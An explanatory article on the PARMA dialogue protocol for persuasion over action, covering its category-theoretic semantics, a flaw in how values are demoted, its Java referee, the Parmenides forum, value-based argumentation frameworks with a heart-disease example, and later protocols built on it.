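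In the 2006 article, Atkinson and colleagues refer readers to the 2005 journal version for further discussion of the semantics. But the 2006 article still omits conditions for "deny action", doesn't list "don't know" and requires objectors to be committed to A, so any repairs to these in the journal version didn't carry over.

### Mapping a dialogue to mathematical objects

The conditions above determine when Mara may say that the 1.30 train gets her to London, but not what her statement means. The group outlined a second, denotational semantics to define this by mapping utterances to mathematical objects. It uses category theory, the study of objects connected by arrows. In a category, two arrows combine into one if the first ends where the second begins. Every object also has an identity arrow to itself.

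In the workshop paper, Atkinson and colleagues represent the world as a category C whose objects include one for each possible state. An action is an arrow from the state in which someone performs it to the state it produces. Other arrows represent causal processes that nobody in the dialogue controls. Combining two arrows means doing one thing after another, and the identity arrow on a state can represent doing nothing.

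To represent truth, the group adds an object Prop for the set of all propositions, an object Ω for the set {True, False}, and a sub-object classifier, which turns any part of an object into a yes-or-no test. If the object is a set of guests and the part is the vegetarians, the test is an arrow that sends each vegetarian to True and everyone else to False. The claim that a goal G is true in a state S becomes a claim that such an arrow runs from Prop to Ω and fits together with certain other arrows.

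The papers don't specify which other arrows, and the method seems to suit some goals better than others. A set of propositions can represent the goal of seeing a friend *and* catching the last train home, but it is less clear how it could represent the goal of seeing the friend *or* phoning him.

Representing values requires a second structure, a space of evaluations E. Each participant orders E, which makes it a category with an arrow from every lower evaluation to every higher one. A value is a functor from C to E, a mapping that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows and preserves how they connect. A full proposal therefore asserts that two states, an action between them, a truth arrow and a value functor exist. An attack denies that one or more of these exist, and a stronger attack may also assert that others do.

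The meaning of a whole dialogue is a sequence of triples, ⟨C₁, E₁, V₁⟩, ⟨C₂, E₂, V₂⟩ and so on, where V is the collection of value functors. Each utterance produces the next triple. In the holiday dialogue, move 8 would contribute the arrow for skiing, move 9 a truth arrow and move 10 a functor for having a good time. Attack 6 would contribute a second arrow from the same starting state. The meaning of the protocol is the collection of sequences for all valid dialogues.

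This approach derives from Discourse Representation Theory, in which linguists build the meaning of a text sentence by sentence. It treats the participants as building a single structure together, which works well while they agree. But if the skier asserts an arrow and the sunbather denies it, the group doesn't explain whether the next C contains that arrow. The commitment stores avoid this problem because each participant has a separate one.

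Atkinson and colleagues chose topos theory, a branch of category theory, because it let them represent "G is true in S" in the same formalism as "A leads from R to S" and "G promotes v". They knew of no denotational semantics for actions outside category theory that could do this. The workshop paper names two more familiar alternatives, possible-worlds models and labelled transition systems, and later work on the same scheme used transition systems.

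They present the result as an outline and say that their assumptions give C only some of the properties of a topos. A full topos also needs, among other things, a way to form pairs of objects. They expected working out both semantics in detail to be "straightforward, if somewhat tedious". In 2005 Atkinson still left this to future work, and put the denotational semantics in an appendix because the axiomatic one was enough to implement the protocol.

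### A problem with demoted values

Because the papers define values as functors, no action can lead to a state that rates lower on any value, a consequence they don't discuss. If an action runs from state α to state β, a functor v has to send it to an arrow from v(α) to v(β). Arrows in E run only upwards or from an evaluation to itself, so v(α) ≤ v(β) for every action. (The papers define these arrows with a strict "less than", but a category needs identity arrows, so the ordering has to be "less than or equal to".)

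A world with one proposition, "Mara has the rent money", shows the problem. It is true in α and false in β, and the only action is buying an expensive train ticket, which leads from α to β. Suppose that thrift can rate each state as low or high. There are four ways to assign the ratings:

| v(α) | v(β) | Effect of buying the ticket | Is v a functor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | None | Yes |
| high | high | None | Yes |
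| low | high | Promotes thrift | Yes |
| high | low | Demotes thrift | No |

The definition excludes only the last row, which Tom needs if he wants to object to the cost. The problem gets worse if we add an action that leads from β back to α, such as working an extra shift. Then v(α) ≤ v(β) and v(β) ≤ v(α), so the two ratings must be equal and buying the ticket can't affect thrift at all.

This analysis assumes that demoting a value means moving to a state with a lower rating. The group could reply that a value rates the goal itself, so that a bad side effect has a low rating of its own. That would allow demotion, but the papers don't define it that way, and a functor on C still has to rate every state, and its ratings can never fall. This matters because in eight of the 34 variants of attack, including attacks 8 and 9, the attacker claims that something demotes a value. The simplest solution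 would be to make each value an ordinary function that rates states regardless of the arrows between them. Ratings could then fall, though values would no longer be functors.

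## Programs, ways of settling disputes, and later uses

The Liverpool group wrote a Java program that enforced PARMA's rules in dialogues between two people. It was a proof of concept, meant to show that people could argue about an action this way. The group eventually wanted software agents to argue with each other, but in this program people chose every move.

### The Java referee

Players took turns to choose a locution and type in its content. The program checked the move's pre-conditions against the commitment stores and the history of the dialogue. If the move was illegal, the program notified the player, who could try another. If it was legal, the program added the new commitments to the player's store and displayed the whole store. Atkinson and colleagues wanted players to see the points they agreed on, where their stores overlapped, and the points they could attack, where their stores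 conflicted.

The history recorded every attempted move, including illegal moves. At the end, the program saved the history and both stores to a file. The group thought this record might help researchers study how often each attack occurred and succeeded.

A dialogue could end in three ways: either player could leave at any time, the players could agree on an action and exit, or a player could reject a denial. If Tom denies that it is raining and Mara rejects his denial, the dialogue ends, even if they could have agreed to take the bus for some other reason. The holiday dialogue could run to 25 moves partly because none of its attacks contains a denial.

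Atkinson tested whether the program applied the conditions of each locution correctly and reported no known bugs. Neither the 2004 technical report nor the 2006 article describes a study with users, so their lessons seem to come from the group's own experience with the program.

One lesson was that the conditions for making a move legally may differ from those for making it honestly, because a referee can't see what players think. For example, Tom can legally deny that it is raining while believing that it is.

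The group also found that the rules might constrain players too little for the program to give them useful help. Natural conversation is very flexible, and the right restrictions depend on what a conversation is for. Atkinson considered a version with fewer pre-conditions but thought the extra flexibility might make the protocol even harder to use correctly.

The third lesson was that progress depends on goodwill, because an uncooperative player can stall without breaking any rules. For example, a player needs to do little more than enter the dialogue before using "state circumstances", so Tom could spend all his turns stating facts about the weather. Atkinson notes that other empirical work had found similar problems. Participants were often confused by a protocol's effects, and a player could win a dispute by exploiting the protocol's quirks.

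Another problem was that casual users needed to know the theory. To object that a Greek holiday would be too much like last year's, the skier had to recognise the objection as attack 9 and know which three locutions make up that attack.

### Parmenides

The group's solution was to stop asking people to choose moves. Parmenides (Persuasive ArguMENt In DEmocracieS) is a web forum that presents a case for a policy and leads members of the public through fixed questions about it. The demonstration used the British government's case for invading Iraq, as it stood before the war in 2003. Users who accepted the case went straight to a farewell page. The others answered questions in this order:

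1. Do you accept the values behind the policy? (attack 16)
2. Would the intended consequences promote those values, and would any consequences compromise them? (attacks 4 and 8)
3. Would the policy have the consequences claimed for it? (attack 2)
4. Could some other action achieve the same consequences? (attack 5)
5. Is the description of the current situation correct? (attack 1)

Anyone who rejected all the values left after the first question, since there was too little common ground for a debate.

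This order is almost the reverse of PARMA's, which starts with the circumstances. A user who thought Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction had to say whether an invasion would remove them before being able to say they didn't exist. Atkinson dealt with this by adding a "not applicable" answer.

The questions cover six of the sixteen attacks. Atkinson left out attacks 3 and 12 to 15, assuming that the government would state a coherent case, and attack 10 because it supports the policy. Attacks 6, 7, 9 and 11 involve a counter-position, which users could set out in a second series of screens by entering up to six circumstances, an action, up to six consequences and up to six reasons for wanting those consequences.

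PARMA's treatment of attack 9 is a weakness. Someone who accepts that an invasion would make the world safer may still oppose it because it would kill people, which is an obvious objection to any war. None of the fixed questions covers harm to other values, so this person has to restate the objection as an argument for a different action.

Parmenides stored the answers in a database so that the government could see which parts of its case people rejected. The government could distinguish between people who thought Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction, people who thought he would disarm without an invasion, and people who thought he would never use the weapons. A moderator could also add a circumstance to the official case if enough users mentioned it.

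Atkinson was satisfied that the intended audience could use Parmenides, though she argued this from its design. The 2006 article calls it a second version of the protocol, but its users never choose a locution and nobody replies to them. Parmenides uses the practical reasoning scheme and some of the attacks, but not the dialogue game.

### Three kinds of dispute

Both programs can locate a disagreement but not settle it. In their 2006 article, Atkinson and colleagues sort the attacks by the kind of dispute they lead to and suggest ways to settle each kind.

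| Dispute about | Attacks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | 1, 2, 4, 12 | Investigate the facts, ask a third party who knows, or defer to a participant with authority on the matter |
| What is best | 5 to 11 | Decide whose wishes count, work out an order of preference, or negotiate |
| Representation | 3, 13, 14, 15, 16 | Agree on the language and logic, preferably before the dialogue starts |

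The group advises settling disputes about facts and representation before disputes about what is best. Different people may have authority over different questions. In government, for instance, advisers establish the facts and ministers choose between actions according to their own values.

Two of the classifications are doubtful. Attack 4 denies that a goal promotes a value, and the table treats this as a question of fact. But if Mara and Tom disagree about whether a phone call does anything for a friendship, it isn't clear what they could investigate. The classification of attack 16 is stranger. The article describes this attack as denying that a value is worth promoting, but classes it as a matter of representation, which a shared vocabulary should resolve. Two people can understand "national glory" in the same way and still disagree about whether it is worth anything. The table in the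 2004 report classifies the attack the same way, but the report's text says that it calls for agreement on how to rank values, which seems right.

Rational people can rank values differently, so a dispute about what is best may have no solution that everyone has to accept. The group wanted a method that could reach a decision for any given ranking and show when the ranking affected the decision.

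### Agents that argue from values

They chose the value-based argumentation framework, which Bench-Capon had published in 2003. It builds on a 1995 model by Phan Minh Dung, in which arguments are points on a graph and attacks are arrows between them. The aim is to find a set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together defend every member against outside attacks. A set that can't be made any larger without losing these properties is called a preferred extension.

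Bench-Capon gave each argument a value and each audience a ranking of values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Factual arguments have the value "truth", which every audience ranks highest. Bench-Capon's frameworks exclude cycles of attack among arguments that share a value, so each ranking gives exactly one preferred extension.

The 2006 article uses these frameworks to change how BDI agents make decisions. An ordinary BDI agent generates options and filters them using its built-in ranking. The redesigned agent also has a function for each value, which scores how far satisfying a desire promotes or demotes that value. The options become arguments in the form of the practical reasoning scheme, and other agents can attack them. The agent then builds a framework from all these arguments, and the preferred extension under its own ranking determines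 what it intends to do.

Agents may assume anything consistent with their beliefs, so an agent can propose an action based on a guess, and a better-informed agent can correct it.

### The heart-disease example

Atkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with an example adapted from work by Sanjay Modgil, in which a patient is at risk from blood clots. The options are aspirin, a more expensive drug called clopidogrel, and doing nothing. Each of three agents knows something different. Jay knows that the patient's platelets are sticky (high "platelet adhesion"), which calls for treatment. Kay knows the patient has a history of gastritis, which makes aspirin risky. El knows that a proton pump inhibitor, which reduces stomach acid, is available.

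| | Agent | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Kay | Assuming that adhesion is low, do nothing, because it is cheap | Cost | |
| A2 | Jay | Adhesion is high | Truth | A1 |
| A3 | Jay | Doing nothing would not reduce clotting | Safety | A1 |
| A4 | Jay | Give aspirin to reduce clotting | Safety | A1, A6 |
| A5 | Kay | Assuming there is no proton pump inhibitor, aspirin would cause dangerous acidity | Safety | A4 |
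| A6 | Jay | Give clopidogrel to reduce clotting | Safety | A6a |
| A6a | El | Aspirin is preferable to clopidogrel | Choice | A4 |
| A7 | All | Clopidogrel costs too much | Cost | A6 |
| A8 | El | A proton pump inhibitor is available | Truth | A5 |

The arguments for aspirin (A4) and clopidogrel (A6) recommend alternatives, so they should attack each other, but both promote safety and the framework doesn't allow a cycle of attacks between arguments with the same value. The group therefore routes clopidogrel's attack through El's preference for aspirin (A6a), which is why that preference attacks the argument for aspirin, odd as this looks. Every audience ranks A6a's value, "choice", lowest, so A6a can never defeat A4, and aspirin beats clopidogrel unless something else defeats aspirin first. In that case A6 can stand, and it defeats A6a.

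The recommendation changes as the agents contribute what they know:

| Arguments so far | If safety ranks above cost | If cost ranks above safety |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | Aspirin | Aspirin |
| A5 added | No acceptable option | No acceptable option |
| A6, A6a and A7 added | Clopidogrel | No acceptable option |
| A8 added | Aspirin | Aspirin |

The agents face a hard choice between safety and cost until El mentions the proton pump inhibitor. El's information removes the objection to aspirin, so they no longer have to choose. The final preferred extension is A2, A3, A4, A6a, A7 and A8 under either ranking.

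This result depends on El's preference as well as on the facts. If El had preferred clopidogrel, the same construction would lead an audience that put safety first to choose clopidogrel and one that put cost first to choose aspirin. The article acknowledges this by saying that the agents must respect El's choice.

The result also depends on a weakness in Kay's opening argument. Kay assumes that platelet adhesion is low, which allows Jay to defeat A1 with a fact. But the article lists no pre-conditions for doing nothing, which is cheap regardless of platelet adhesion. If Kay dropped the assumption, only A3 and A4 would still attack A1. Both rest on safety, so A1 would survive for an audience that put cost first, and the two rankings would no longer lead to the same recommendation.

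The framework also accepts factual claims without testing them. If Kay insisted that there was no proton pump inhibitor, her claim and El's would attack each other, and both would have the same value, truth. The framework excludes such cycles, so the agents would have to settle the matter some other way. This fits the group's advice to resolve facts first.

The seven agents who debate the invasion of Iraq in Atkinson's thesis, with names such as Tony, Robin and Jacques, don't reach agreement so easily. Robin denies that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. Michael objects that an invasion would harm international relations, and Tony and Donald reply that they rank world security higher. Each agent's conclusion depends on how it ranks the values, which Atkinson regards as a realistic picture of the actual debate.

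The agents in these examples don't use PARMA's locutions. They put forward whole arguments, and the framework does the work of deciding between them.

### Later protocols

Later work reused the practical reasoning scheme and its critical questions more often than the locutions. In 2007, Atkinson and Bench-Capon restated the scheme using action-based alternating transition systems, which model the world as a set of states and the joint actions that lead from one state to another. A joint action includes what every agent does, so whether Mara's train journey ends in a meeting can depend on whether her friend waits for her.

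*A Dialogue Game Protocol for Co-operative Plan Proposals*, by Medellin-Gasque, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, uses the same kind of model. It gives each change of state a separate sign for each value, so one action can promote friendship and demote thrift. This avoids two problems in PARMA's notation, which let each goal affect only one value and had a denotational semantics that could not represent demotion.

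ProCLAIM applies the scheme to a narrower problem. Doctors who have access to a donated organ may discard it as unsuitable when doctors elsewhere could use it safely. In *Agents Deliberating Over Action Proposals Using the ProCLAIM Model*, Tolchinsky, Atkinson and colleagues describe a game in which software agents for the two groups of doctors argue about a transplant. A mediator agent tells them which moves are available, checks their arguments against medical guidelines, and weighs the arguments using past cases and the agents' reputations.

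The game starts from the presumption that the transplant is appropriate, and an opponent has to identify some harm it would cause. For example, the donor's side may object that the graft could fail because the donor smoked. The recipient's side can reply that the donor had no chronic lung disease. If the donor has a bacterial infection, the recipient's side can propose adding penicillin to the treatment, but this allows a new objection, that the recipient is allergic to penicillin.

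Tolchinsky and colleagues start from the Liverpool scheme but drop its value element, because every agent is trying to promote the recipient's quality of life. They use only some of the critical questions. Each move is either an argument that follows one of their own schemes or a critical question, so the game doesn't use PARMA's locutions. They call the game deliberation, but it looks a lot like persuasion because it opens with a proposal that one side attacks and the other defends.

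The 2012 protocol for co-operative plans is closer to PARMA. Medellin-Gasque and colleagues say they based it partly on the 2005 journal version, and they extend the scheme from single actions to plans. Their critical questions fall into seven layers, from the elements of an individual action to alternatives to the whole plan, and some concern timing and how actions combine. If the agents reject an action within a plan, they can move from persuasion to deliberation about what to do instead.

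Like PARMA, the protocol has moves for entering and leaving a dialogue, but it takes most of its locutions from Fatio, an earlier protocol by McBurney and Parsons. These include "assert", "question", "challenge", "justify" and "retract". This avoids several difficulties in PARMA's printed rules. A speaker proposes a complete plan in one move and becomes committed to all its elements, rather than building it up over five statements as in PARMA. An objector refers to a critical question by number and doesn't have to be committed to the plan first. "Retract" removes a commitment, which no PARMA locution does.

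Medellin-Gasque and colleagues implemented the rules in a shared data space where agents post their moves. The system checks each move and ignores illegal ones. Much like the Java referee for PARMA, the implementation shows that a computer can enforce the rules. The researchers left strategies for choosing good questions to future work.

PARMA has no way to open a nested dialogue, a gap that Riley, Atkinson and colleagues address in *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion*. Their system lets autonomous agents conduct inquiries within practical reasoning, so a dispute about the facts need not end the conversation. It builds on an existing formal model of value-based argumentation.

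The restaurant program by Kirchev and colleagues also does not use PARMA's locutions, although it deals with persuasion over action. They started with six speech acts from a dialogue system by Henry Prakken: "claim", "why", "since", "concede", "retract" and "question". While building the program, they added "counterclaim", for objecting to an option, and "concede-since", for adding a criterion to the group's shared standard.
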